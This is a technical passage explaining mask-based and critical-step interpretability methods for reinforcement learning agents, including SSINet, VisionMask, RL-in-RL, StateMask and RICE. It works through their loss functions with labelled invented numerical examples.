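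Their main analysis of failure concerns agents on unfamiliar roads. They trained the agent on a map with simple bends and a plain grass background, then tested it on ten maps that combined five routes with plain or city scenery. Its return fell sharply on several of the harder maps. In one typical failure, the car had to turn left at a corner surrounded by grass and a lake. Over successive frames, the mask faded from the white edge line and spread over the lake and grass, and the car got stuck. Shi and colleagues use the term *attention shift* for cases like this, where unfamiliar scenery draws the agent's attention away from the features it needs.

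Another possible explanation is that the decoder, which had also learned from the first map, produced unreliable masks at the new corner, whatever the agent was using. The researchers did not report a direct test, such as removing the lake from the frames and checking whether the car then made the turn.

### Sufficient and necessary masks

SSINet's loss checks what the agent does with the visible part of the frame, but not what it could do with the hidden part. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives exact definitions of the two tests. Let $f(s)$ be the model's output and $f_S(s)$ its average output when it knows only the features in the set $S$ and random values replace the others. With $S^c$ for the features outside $S$ and $\varnothing$ for no features at all, the set $S$ is

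$$\text{sufficient if } |f(s) - f_S(s)| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{necessary if } |f_{S^c}(s) - f_\varnothing(s)| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. A sufficient set preserves the output by itself. Without a necessary set, the model does no better than if it knew nothing.

The agent with the two road lines shows how these can differ. In the invented figures below, it has four possible actions and turns left with probability 0.90 when it sees the whole frame. When neither line is visible, it takes each action with probability 0.25.

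| Mask shows | Probability of "left" from the visible part | Probability of "left" from the hidden part | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| White line | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Yellow line | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Both lines | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the white line is sufficient but not necessary. An interpreter that penalises mask size heavily enough will show one line and hide the other, and nothing in SSINet's loss determines which. If somebody painted over the white line, the agent would use the yellow line and still make the turn. A reader who sees only the white line in the mask might wrongly predict that the car would miss the turn.

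Dabkowski and Gal found the same difference in a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region contained part of one seal's face, which was enough for the classifier to be more than 90% confident. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the classification was much larger. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that many of these methods fit a single formula with two losses, one for the image with only the masked region left in and one for the image with that region cut out.

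*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* targets both properties at once by minimising a weighted average of the two gaps, $w \cdot \text{sufficiency gap} + (1-w) \cdot \text{necessity gap}$, over sets up to a given size. With equal weights, a single line scores 0.325 and both lines together score 0. If the best set has a combined score of $\varepsilon$, its sufficiency gap is at most $\varepsilon/w$ and its necessity gap is at most $\varepsilon/(1-w)$. The disadvantage is that the set may have to be larger, as it is here.

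### VisionMask: one mask for each action

VisionMask adds a requirement of this kind for reinforcement learning agents. Zuo, Khan and colleagues released it in November 2024 and published it at the IJCAI conference in 2025. Also unlike SSINet, it produces a separate mask for each of the agent's $K$ possible actions. An image classifier usually gives the wrong labels probabilities near zero, but an agent may rate a rejected action almost as highly as the one it takes. Zuo and colleagues therefore want to show what favours each action.

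VisionMask's network is a standard design for dividing images into regions. Unlike SSINet's decoder, it doesn't reuse the agent's feature extractor. For each mask $m_i$, the training program makes two versions of the frame:

$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i), \qquad \tilde{s}_i = s \odot (1 - m_i) + r \odot m_i$$

The first keeps what the mask selects, and the second keeps the rest. The reference $r$ fills the gaps and is usually the game's background, such as an empty sea in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. This choice also avoids SSINet's difficulty with black objects. The derivative of $s_i$ with respect to the mask is $s - r$, so any pixel that differs from the background can provide a gradient for training the mask.

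A filler can still add misleading evidence. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a classifier mistakes a green patch for grass, which makes the label "giraffe" more likely. They varied the filler at random during training so that their network could not adapt to any one filler. VisionMask instead uses a fixed reference for each environment or frame.

The frozen agent receives every version of the frame and returns a raw score for each action. Write $z_{ij}$ for the score of action $j$ when the agent sees the frame through the mask for action $i$, and $a$ for the action the agent originally chose. The first two terms of the loss are

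$$L_{\text{pos}} = -\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}}, \qquad L_{\text{neg}} = -\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

Suppose there are three actions, the agent chose "left", and it gives these scores:

| Mask | Score of "left" | Score of "right" | Score of "straight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| For "left" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| For "right" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| For "straight" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

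$L_{\text{pos}}$ uses the first row. Through the mask for "left", the agent chooses left with probability $e^3/(e^3+1+1) \approx 0.91$, so this term is small. It is a form of action matching. $L_{\text{neg}}$ uses the first column, where the corresponding fraction is $e^3/(e^3+e+1) \approx 0.84$. If the mask for "right" also showed the object that makes the agent go left, the 1 in that column might become a 3, which would lower the fraction to 0.49 and raise the loss. $L_{\text{neg}}$ thus discourages the network from drawing the same mask for every action. Dabkowski and Gal had a similar problem with image classes. Their network masked the most prominent object regardless of the class they requested, until they began to include requests for classes that were not in the picture.

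The third term concerns the hidden remainder. With $\tilde{p}_{ij}$ for the probability of action $j$ when the agent sees $\tilde{s}_i$, it is

$$L_{\text{ne}} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde{p}_{ij}\log \tilde{p}_{ij}$$

This term is lowest when the agent gives all actions equal probability, which means that nothing in the remainder leads it to prefer one. In the example with two lines, a mask that shows only the white line would do badly on this term, because the agent would still turn left when it saw the yellow line in the remainder.

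A fourth term controls size by penalising the distance between each mask's average value and a target $a_{\max}$:

$$L_{\text{area}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \left|\,\overline{m}_k - a_{\max}\right|$$

The full loss is $L_{\text{pos}} + L_{\text{neg}} + \lambda_{\text{ne}} L_{\text{ne}} + \lambda_{\text{area}} L_{\text{area}}$, where the two $\lambda$s are weights. Like SSINet, VisionMask learns by gradient descent through the frozen agent. Once trained, it can explain new frames without access to the agent's parameters, but training requires a differentiable agent. The method therefore could not explain a chess program such as Stockfish, which SARFA did explain.

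Some of these terms conflict. Zuo and colleagues want the mask for an unchosen action to be able to stay blank, but the absolute value in the area term penalises a blank mask as well as a large one. The remainder term also applies to all $K$ masks. If the mask for "right" leaves out the object that makes the agent go left, as $L_{\text{neg}}$ requires, that object stays in the remainder, and $L_{\text{ne}}$ penalises it. The masks for unchosen actions are therefore a compromise that depends on how the terms are weighted, and the mask for the chosen action is easier to interpret.

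Requiring equal probabilities can also be a poor test of whether the remainder is uninformative. An agent that usually accelerates may favour accelerating even on an empty road. The definition of necessity given earlier would compare the remainder with the agent's usual behaviour when it has no information. VisionMask instead rewards a remainder that pushes this agent away from accelerating.

An experiment on Super Mario Bros. gives some idea of how much each term contributes. Zuo and colleagues deleted pixels in order of mask value, highest first, and measured the average probability of the chosen action as they did so. A lower average means the mask was better at identifying pixels the agent needed. The average was 23.7% with only the first two terms, 23.8% with the remainder term added, and 20.4% with the area term as well. Without a limit on size, the masks probably showed so much that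 the remainder was already uninformative. They did not test the area term without the remainder term, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the remainder term.

They also edited individual frames, much as Atrey and colleagues recommend. In one Mario frame, the agent jumped to the right at a brick wall, and the mask gave the wall about 29% of the importance. When they removed the wall, the agent switched to a faster jump, but removing the ground behind Mario changed nothing. In a Seaquest frame, the submarine was about to dive with a full oxygen tank, and the mask gave the oxygen gauge more than half of the importance. When they removed half of the gauge, the submarine stayed at the surface. These edits test particular objects and are easier to understand than an average over deleted pixels. Across six environments, VisionMask's masks preserved the agent's chosen action in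 88% to nearly 100% of test frames.

### Matching actions over an episode

SSINet and VisionMask learn from separate pairs of states and actions, but a frame can also affect what an agent does later. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended SSINet to whole episodes. Their interpreter, TSCI, minimises

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(D\big(\pi(\tilde{s}_t), \pi(s_t)\big) + \kappa\,\big|v(\tilde{s}_t) - v(s_t)\big|\Big) + \beta \sum_t \lVert m_t \rVert_1$$

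where $D$ is a distance between actions, $v$ is the agent's estimate of its return, and $\kappa$ and $\beta$ are weights. TSCI again reuses the agent's feature extractor and trains only a decoder by gradient descent, this time on 10,000 episodes of 64 steps.

The method starts from Granger causality, the idea that a cause helps to predict its later effects. In the original definition, a feature is a cause if hiding it moves the agent's action further from the best possible action $a^*$. Nobody knows $a^*$, but the triangle inequality removes it:

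$$D(a^*, \tilde{a}) - D(a^*, a) \le D(\tilde{a}, a)$$

where $a$ is the action from the full state and $\tilde{a}$ the action from the masked state. If the right-hand side is close to zero, the hidden features cannot have helped the agent much. What remains is action matching, with an optional term for the value estimate. For an agent without memory, the sum over an episode only gives earlier steps more weight. It makes a greater difference for a recurrent agent, which carries information from one step to the next, because masking one frame can then change later actions.

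In the racing game Enduro, where each state contains four successive frames, TSCI's masks highlighted cars mainly in the last two. The researchers then hid parts of the frames from the agent. Changing any one of the first three frames lowered its performance only a little, while changing the last one lowered it more. Performance nearly collapsed when they changed the last three together, but not when they changed the first three and left the last intact. This fits the masks' emphasis on recent frames. It also shows that the agent can use an earlier frame when a later one is missing, which a mask for the intact state would not reveal.

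## Learning a mask that preserves the agent's reward

SSINet, VisionMask and TSCI judge a mask mainly by the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues think a mask should instead keep the features that the agent's reward depends on. A classifier learns to reproduce correct labels, so a mask that preserves its output also preserves what the training aimed at. A reinforcement learning agent has no correct actions to copy and learns whatever actions bring reward, so they conclude that matching its actions explains the neural network but not the agent.

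In one of Yang and colleagues' two examples, a driving agent has to avoid an oncoming car and might steer left by 0.12 or by 0.15. Either action gets it past the car and earns the same reward. A mask trained to match the agent's actions has to preserve the exact number, so it may include parts of the scene that matter only for choosing 0.15 over 0.12. Yang and colleagues compare this to overfitting.

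In the other example, balls are falling and the agent moves right. It is probably heading for the middle ball if the task is to catch balls, or getting away from the one on the left if the task is to dodge them. Yang and colleagues argue that action matching would highlight the same features in both cases, because the state and the action are the same.

The ball example is less convincing than the driving one. Agents that learned opposite tasks would normally have different networks, and an action-matching mask depends on how the network responds to many masked versions of the frame. The two agents' action-matching masks would be guaranteed to match only if their networks responded alike to all of those versions. In that case, reward matching could still produce different masks, but the difference would come from the tasks, since the networks would behave identically.

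### The interpreter's reward

RL-in-RL takes over SSINet's design, in which the agent's frozen feature extractor feeds a trainable decoder that draws the mask $m$. The difference lies in what happens after the agent has chosen its actions. Let $a = \pi(s)$ be the action from the full state and $\tilde{a}$ the action from the masked state $m \odot s$. The environment's reward function $R$ then gives two rewards:

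$$r = R(s, a), \qquad r' = R(s, \tilde{a})$$

Both rewards come from the original state $s$. The mask changes what the agent sees but not the situation it is in, so an oncoming car that the mask hides can still hit it.

Features that matter for the reward need not appear in the reward function. In the Duckietown simulator (Chevalier-Boisvert, Golemo and colleagues, 2018, *Duckietown Environments for OpenAI Gym*), each piece of road has an invisible curve, and the default reward depends on how closely the car follows it. The painted lines affect the reward only through the agent's steering. A reward-matching mask should therefore leave out any line that the agent ignores or that changes its steering without changing its reward.

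The interpreter earns its own reward for keeping the two numbers close together:

$$\tilde{r} = -D(r, r')$$

where $D$ is a distance. The best possible value is 0. An action that earns 0.1 more than the original costs the interpreter as much as one that earns 0.1 less, so it cannot gain by making the agent play better. Yang and colleagues call $D$ the mean squared error in one place and the Euclidean distance in another. For a single pair of rewards, the first is the square of the difference and the second is its absolute value.

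As the first section explained, the environment returns a reward without a derivative, so gradient descent cannot carry the reward error back to the mask. Yang and colleagues get around this by treating the decoder and the frozen agent together as a new policy, $\tilde{\pi}(s) = \pi(m \odot s)$. Its actions are ordinary steering or joystick commands, and PPO can train it like any other policy, except that only the decoder's parameters change. The full objective adds the usual penalty for the size of the mask:

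$$J = \mathbb{E}[\tilde{r}] - \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Leaving out PPO's limit on the size of each update, the gradient with respect to the decoder's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{r}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(\tilde{a} \mid m \odot s)\big] - \alpha \nabla_\theta \lVert m \rVert_1$$

In the earlier example of this formula, the interpreter decided at random whether to show a paddle. Here the decoder always produces the same mask for the same frame, and the randomness comes from the action the agent takes given the masked frame. RL-in-RL backpropagates from the probability of that action through the frozen agent to the mask. It therefore needs a differentiable agent, as SSINet does, but not a differentiable environment. The size penalty can be differentiated directly, without sampling.

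Suppose the agent avoids a car by steering left 0.15 when it sees the whole frame. When it sees the masked frame, it has the three options in this invented table. The game gives +1 for avoiding the car and −1 for hitting it, and $D$ is the absolute difference.

| Action with the masked frame | Probability | Reward from the game | Interpreter's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left by 0.15 | 0.3 | +1 | 0 | +0.4 |
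| Left by 0.12 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Straight on | 0.2 | −1 | −2 | −1.6 |

The interpreter's average reward is −0.4, and the advantage of each action is its reward minus this average. PPO adjusts the decoder so that the agent goes straight less often. The two left turns have the same advantage, so restoring the exact angle of 0.15 does not increase the interpreter's reward.

PPO has to estimate that average of −0.4 for each state. The agent already has a value estimate from its own training, but that estimate predicts the return in the game. Yang and colleagues therefore retrain the last layer of the part of the network that produces it.

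### One step per episode

The training loop is short:

1. Take a state, draw its mask, and let the agent choose an action from the masked frame.
2. Find the rewards for this action and for the agent's original action, both in the same unmasked state.
3. Store the state, the action from the masked frame and the interpreter's reward, and end the episode.
4. After collecting a batch of these, update the decoder with PPO, and repeat until the training converges.

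Each episode lasts only one step because the comparison makes sense only if both actions start from the same state. If the agent steers by 0.12 instead of 0.15, the car ends up in a slightly different place, and nearly every pixel of the next camera image changes. In a longer episode, the interpreter would be comparing rewards from two different situations, and any difference in reward could come from the situations as much as from the mask.

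This problem is a *contextual bandit*, in which the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward, and its choice has no effect on the next situation. This form makes learning much easier than in an ordinary game, because the interpreter never has to work out which of many earlier steps earned a reward. It also means the basic version of RL-in-RL ignores every consequence after the first step.

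It is not clear where RL-in-RL's training states come from. Shi and colleagues trained SSINet on states they recorded while the agent played. Yang and colleagues say that in RL-in-RL, the environment resets after every interaction and supplies an initial state. Taken literally, this would mean that the interpreter trains only on the openings of games. But they show masks for scenes from the middle of games, so they probably started episodes from such scenes too, although they do not explain how. Resetting might give varied enough states in a driving simulator that puts the car at a random place on the road, but it would not in most Atari games.

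The choice of training states matters because the objective is an average over them. If 95% of them show a straight road, bad masks at corners have little effect on the objective, even though users may most want an explanation there.

RL-in-RL also needs more access to the environment than action matching. SSINet can learn from a recording of states and actions without running the game again. RL-in-RL can't learn from a recording of rewards alone, because the recording lacks the reward for the action the agent would have taken if it had seen the masked state. Unless the reward function is available as a separate formula, the researcher has to save the environment's state, try one action, restore the state and try the other.

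Simulators can often save and restore their state. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) describes a training method that tries new continuations from states the agent has already visited. For Atari games, the method saves and restores the game with functions built into the standard Atari software. For simulated robots, the saved information includes the positions and speeds of the joints, the simulation time and the state of the random number generator.

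A physical car has no such function. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes the same limitation for the "vine" method, which trains an agent by trying several actions from one state. Vine estimates each action's advantage much better than following a single course of play does, but it requires many more simulator runs and a system that can return to an arbitrary state. Using RL-in-RL on a physical car would require a simulator of the car or a learned model of its rewards.

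Restoring the random number generator can change which mask scores best. Suppose an action earns +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the simulator draws the outcome afresh each time, the rewards from two tries of the action differ by 2 half the time, so the average squared difference is 2. A different action that always earns 0 has a squared difference of only 1, so a mask that makes the agent choose the wrong action would score better. Restoring the generator gives both tries the same random numbers, so repeating the agent's action gives a difference of 0, as it should.

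### How the size penalty selects a mask

A driving example, again with invented numbers, shows how the two parts of the objective work together. In one frame, the right white line covers 6% of the image, the yellow centre line 4% and the left white line 5%. When the agent sees the whole image, it steers left by 0.15 and earns a reward of 0.80. $D$ is the absolute difference, and the penalty is $\alpha$ times the share of the image that the mask shows. The best score in each column is in bold.

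| Lines shown | Mask area | Steering | Reward | Reward error | Score, α = 0.1 | Score, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.015 | −0.060 |
| Right and yellow | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0 | **−0.010** | −0.040 |
| Right and left | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.01 | −0.021 | −0.054 |
| Yellow and left | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.059 | −0.086 |
| Right | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.01 | −0.016 | **−0.034** |
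| Yellow | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.08 | −0.084 | −0.096 |
| Left | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.105 | −0.120 |
| None | 0 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.150 | −0.150 |

The mask hides the left line at any positive $\alpha$ because the agent steers slightly differently without it but still earns the full reward. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the mask shows the right and yellow lines. At $\alpha = 0.4$, keeping the yellow line adds a penalty of 0.016 but reduces the reward error by only 0.01, so the mask shows only the right line. A blank mask would be optimal only if $\alpha$ were above about 2.3.

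The result also depends on the distance $D$. If the interpreter squares the reward error, an error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0001 and has little effect. The right line alone is then the best mask at $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.4 the best mask is the yellow line, which is only slightly better than a blank mask and leaves the agent with a reward of only 0.72. Repeating the experiments would require knowing which distance Yang and colleagues used.

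The scale of the rewards also matters because, with the absolute difference, doubling every reward in the game has the same effect on the choice of mask as halving $\alpha$. In Atari games, Yang and colleagues reduce the rewards during training to −1, 0 or 1. In the Duckietown frames for which they report rewards, the values range from about 1.4 to 3.8, so the same $\alpha$ has a different effect in the two environments. Reducing the rewards also hides differences within a game. If the interpreter receives the reduced rewards as well, a mask that makes the agent take a small bonus instead of a large one is not penalized.

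Yang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.4 in AirRaid, an Atari game in which the player fights off aircraft above a row of buildings. At 0, the mask highlighted almost the whole screen, as expected when the objective does not penalize showing more. As $\alpha$ rose, the background and the buildings faded. The player and the aircraft also became fainter but remained the most prominent objects.

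This order is plausible, since the player and the aircraft directly affect the score. But the evidence comes from pictures of one game. Yang and colleagues do not report the reward error at each value of $\alpha$, so a reader cannot tell which of the sparser masks, if any, still preserved the agent's reward.

The tested values also suggest that the written formula omits a scaling factor. An Atari frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. If the penalty summed the mask's values, it would be about 706 for a fully visible frame at $\alpha = 0.1$. Two rewards between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so the interpreter would hide everything. Yang and colleagues probably averaged the mask over its pixels, as the driving example above does.

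They also add a cutoff $\beta$ to the mask. It turns each value $x$ into

$$\max\left(0, \frac{x - \beta}{1 - \beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a value of 0.08 becomes 0, a value of 0.55 becomes 0.5, and a value of 1 stays at 1. This cutoff is meant to speed up training. In AirRaid, the masks looked mostly the same for $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3, so $\beta$ seems to matter much less than $\alpha$.

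Varying $\alpha$ for both RL-in-RL and action matching did not change how their masks differed, so the difference is unlikely to come from a poor choice of $\alpha$ for one of them.

### Following the reward for several steps

The one-step masks for the Duckietown agent mostly showed the right white line. When only the left line was in view, they showed its near part. In the racing game Enduro, the masks showed the edges of the road, the agent's own position and the other cars, but gave less weight to distant parts of the road. In Breakout, they showed the ball, the paddle and, in one frame, the top of the brick wall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent prefers to send the ball there because it can get more reward. Atrey and colleagues tested a similar claim by moving the bricks, but Yang and colleagues did not run such a test.

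To check that the masks preserve the reward, Yang and colleagues compare the agent's actions and rewards with and without the mask in six Duckietown frames. In every frame the two rewards agree to four decimal places, while the actions differ. In one frame, the agent steers left by 0.59 in one case and right by 0.40 in the other, and earns 3.7743 both times. They take this as evidence that different actions can serve the same goal.

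The agreement is almost too exact for that. Their reward function includes a term for speed, yet in another frame the reward was 3.1084 for speed commands of both 0.92 and 0.66, possibly because the command had not yet affected the car when the simulator calculated the reward. Duckietown's *AI-DO technical updates*, about the simulator for a driving competition, mention a simulated delay of 100 milliseconds and a car that takes about a second to get up to speed. Yang and colleagues do not say whether their version of the simulator had such a delay.

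If an action cannot affect the reward in the same step, every mask has a reward error of zero, so the procedure favors the smallest mask, which leaves the screen blank. The masks in Duckietown were not blank, so the action presumably did affect the reward in some of the training states. But the equal rewards in the six frames are weak evidence that the masks kept the right features, because a blank mask might have led to the same rewards.

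The K-step version, RL-in-RL$^K$, compares rewards over a longer stretch. It starts two runs from the same state $s_t$. One begins with the agent's original action $a_t$ and the other with the action $\tilde{a}_t$ that the agent chooses behind the mask. After this first action, the agent sees full frames in both runs and acts as usual. Let $r_i(x)$ be the reward at step $i$ of the run that begins with action $x$, counting from 0. The discounted total for a run and the interpreter's reward are

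$$G_K(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i\, r_i(x), \qquad \tilde{r}^K_t = -D\big(G_K(a_t),\, G_K(\tilde{a}_t)\big)$$

With $K = 1$ this is the basic method, and if $K$ covers the rest of the episode, the interpreter compares full returns. The two runs may now pass through different states, but this no longer makes the comparison invalid, because both start from the same state and the difference between them is the effect of the first action.

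Suppose a wrong turn has no effect at first but reduces the agent's reward by 1 five steps later. The one-step error is 0. With $K = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$, so minimizing it favors keeping whatever feature prevents the wrong turn. A delay of a few steps between command and movement would no longer matter either.

When Yang and colleagues tried $K = 10$ in Duckietown, the masks still highlighted the left and right white lines, but further ahead on the road. This fits the longer horizon, since a small steering error has time to carry the car towards that stretch of road. They show the shift in example frames but do not measure its size.

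The formula masks only one decision. If hiding a line makes the car drift, the agent sees the line again at the next step and can steer back. The K-step error therefore measures the effect of a single masked decision after any correction. It can be small even if the agent would leave the road with every decision masked.

Longer comparisons also need more simulation. Judging one action takes two simulator steps in the basic version and 20 with $K = 10$. In the Pong example from the first section, the point came 20 steps after the winning shot. To include that point, $K$ would have to be at least 21, which means at least 42 simulator steps for every action the interpreter tries.

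## Learning which moments decide the outcome

RL-in-RL chooses pixels by changing one action and measuring what happens to the reward. The same measurement can also be used to choose moments. Interpreters such as SSINet and RL-in-RL draw a mask for every frame, so a reader who wants to know why an agent lost a point in Pong has to look through all of them. Many masks explain decisions that made no difference, such as where the agent moved its paddle while the ball was flying towards the opponent.

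Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that in many tasks, most decisions hardly affect the result. A car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without consequences, but a car following another has to brake at once if the one ahead brakes hard. The second situation is a *critical step*, a moment at which replacing the agent's action changes the return a great deal. Huang and colleagues think that a person deciding whether to trust an agent mainly needs to see what it does at these moments.

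A study with 72 people tested this idea, using invented sets of critical moments from Pong. Participants who saw the paddle move the wrong way at a critical moment trusted the agent much less than those who saw a correct set. When an important moment was missing, which should have suggested that the agent did not recognise it, participants reported about as much trust as with the correct set. A list of critical moments seems to help people notice wrong actions more than missing moments.

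### Three ways to rank moments

Huang and colleagues find critical moments from the agent's own action-values. They count a state as critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. If three paddle moves have values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the difference is 0.5. If all three are worth 0.9, it is zero. Huang and colleagues also tried looking for states in which the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter, so they used a training method that rewards randomness. Even then, they found action-values more reliable.

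In *Lazy-MDPs* (2022), Jacq, Ferret and colleagues make choosing when to act part of the agent's task. At each step, the agent can choose an action itself or defer to a default policy, and it is penalized whenever it chooses for itself. So it learns to act only when the benefit of its own choice exceeds the penalty. The same idea gives a score, the *lazy gap*, for agents trained in the ordinary way. *StateMask* defines it as the value of the best action minus the average value over actions. If every action has equal weight in the average, this is the quantity that Huang and colleagues compare with their threshold.

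*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses recorded episodes, rather than action-values, to train a model that predicts an episode's final reward from its states and actions. A recurrent network first encodes each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that captures which data points tend to vary together, then relates steps to one another and similar episodes to one another. The model ends with a weighted sum over steps, and the weights show how important each step is. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 50 is equally important in all of them. The paper also describes versions that adapt the explanation to a single episode.

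EDGE finds steps that predict the result, but a different action at those steps might not have changed it. In a Pong episode that the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Those steps predict the loss very well, but by then the paddle may have been too far away for any action to save the point.

### StateMask: random actions that leave the return unchanged

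StateMask, from 2023, tests the effect of actions by replacing them. A second policy, the mask network, watches the game alongside the frozen target agent. At each step:

1. The target agent and the mask network both receive the state $s_t$.
2. The target agent picks its action as usual.
3. The mask network outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent's action goes to the game. If it outputs 1, a random action goes to the game instead.
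4. The game moves on to the next state and returns a reward.

The mask network has to replace many actions without changing the agent's average return. If it succeeds, the actions it replaced were unimportant. After training, the importance of a step is the probability that the network keeps the agent's action there.

The mask network is trained with the target agent as part of its environment. It needs the agent's actions but not its parameters or value estimates, so the agent doesn't have to be differentiable. The mask network learns from whole episodes, unlike the basic version of RL-in-RL, which learns from single steps. Training takes from 800 steps for the simple balancing game CartPole to 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II.

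Training on whole episodes accounts for the combined effect of several actions, which scoring each step separately can miss. One random move early in the ball's flight back may do no harm, because the paddle can still recover, but ten in a row may lose the point, even if the lazy gap is small at every step. A mask network that replaced all ten actions would lower the return, so it has to leave the agent enough of its own actions to reach the ball. Similarly, masks over a whole frame account for the combined effect of hiding several patches, which saliency maps that hide one patch at a time can miss.

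The result also depends on what the random actions are. On Huang and colleagues' empty highway, a slight change of steering does no harm, but a random steering command could be a sharp turn. If steps were judged by the effect of such commands, almost every step at high speed would be critical, even though driving straight is an easy decision.

### Why the absolute value causes trouble

Let $\eta_0$ be the target agent's expected return and $\eta_\theta$ its expected return when a mask network with parameters $\theta$ replaces some of its actions. StateMask's objective is

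$$\min_\theta \; |\eta_\theta - \eta_0|$$

with the condition that the network replaces at least a certain share of actions, which rules out the trivial solution of replacing none.

PPO can raise or lower a return, but it can't directly minimise an absolute difference. If we raise the masked return $\eta_\theta$ whenever it is below the agent's return and lower it whenever it is above, it can oscillate without settling. For example, if the agent's return is 0.80, the masked return starts at 0.78, and each update changes the masked return by 0.05, it will alternate between 0.83 and 0.78.

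*StateMask* avoids this by setting a ceiling. The new masked return must be at least as high as the old one, and it must not be further above the target than the old one was below it:

$$\eta_{\text{old}} \le \eta_\theta \le 2\eta_0 - \eta_{\text{old}}$$

If the return starts at 0.78, the new return must lie between 0.78 and 0.82. This rules out the jump to 0.83 and keeps the return at least as close to 0.80 as before.

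The training program can't know a new network's return before trying it out. It uses an estimate $L(\theta)$, which it calculates from games played with the old network. A result from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* limits the error of this estimate as long as the new network behaves much like the old one. The problem becomes

$$\max_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le 2\eta_0 - \eta_{\text{old}} - \delta, \quad \text{share replaced} \ge c, \quad \text{change in behaviour} \le \delta$$

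where $c$ and $\delta$ are constants. In practice, the program uses PPO with a multiplier $\lambda$ that starts at 0, grows while the estimate is above the ceiling and shrinks while it is below. Training raises the masked return as long as $\lambda$ is under 1 and lowers it when $\lambda$ is over 1, so a brief overshoot need not reverse the direction. A bonus with weight $w$ encourages the network to replace more actions.

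The proof that the gap never grows applies only when the masked return starts below the agent's own. If the agent's return is 0.80 and random actions have raised it to 0.85, the new return would have to be both at least 0.85 and at most 0.75, which is impossible. Random actions can easily raise the return of a weak agent, because they may correct its mistakes. The program also replaces the conditions in the proof with approximations. In the researchers' experiments, the gap nevertheless shrank steadily in all ten games.

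### RICE: a bonus for every random action

*RICE*, from 2024, removes the absolute value with an assumption: in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Let the expected loss from a random action in state $s$ be

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{random}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

and let $m(s)$ be the probability that the mask network replaces the action there. A standard result about the difference between two policies then gives

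$$\eta_\theta - \eta_0 = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[m(s)\,\ell(s)\big]$$

where the average is over the states that the masked agent visits. The assumption means that $\ell(s)$ is never negative, so masking can never raise the return. Bringing the two returns closer together is then the same as making the masked return as high as possible, which ordinary PPO can do. To keep the network from replacing nothing, RICE adds a bonus $\alpha$ for each replaced action:

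$$R' = R + \alpha\, a^m$$

where $a^m$ is 1 if the network replaces the action and 0 if it keeps it.

Replacing a single action changes the total reward by $\alpha - \ell(s)$ on average, so it increases the expected total reward exactly when the expected loss $\ell(s)$ is less than $\alpha$. The invented example below shows this for one rally in Pong, where winning the point is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0.

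| Position of the ball | Chance of winning, agent's action | Chance of winning, random action | Expected loss | α = 0.0001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying towards the opponent | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 | Replace | Replace | Replace |
| Just starting back | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.005 | Keep | Replace | Replace |
| Halfway back | 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.04 | Keep | Keep | Replace |
| About to reach the paddle | 0.90 | 0.400 | 0.50 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

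The rule is only approximate over a whole episode, because each replacement also affects which states come later and how much reward the agent would lose from further random actions.

RICE gives the value of $\alpha$ as 0.01 in one place and 0.0001 in another, and switching between them would change the second row of this example. Average returns also range from about −24 to nearly 3,800 across the tasks, so the same $\alpha$ is a much stricter limit in some than in others. RICE reports that values from 0.0001 to 0.01 made little difference to its test scores, which depend on how the network ranks the steps rather than on how many it keeps.

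That ranking of steps is not fully reliable, because it depends partly on when training stops. Under the rule above, the best possible network would always keep some actions and always replace the others, so it would not distinguish a loss of 0.04 from one of 0.50 if both were above $\alpha$. A real network gives intermediate probabilities, probably because training pushes it harder towards keeping an action when the loss is large.

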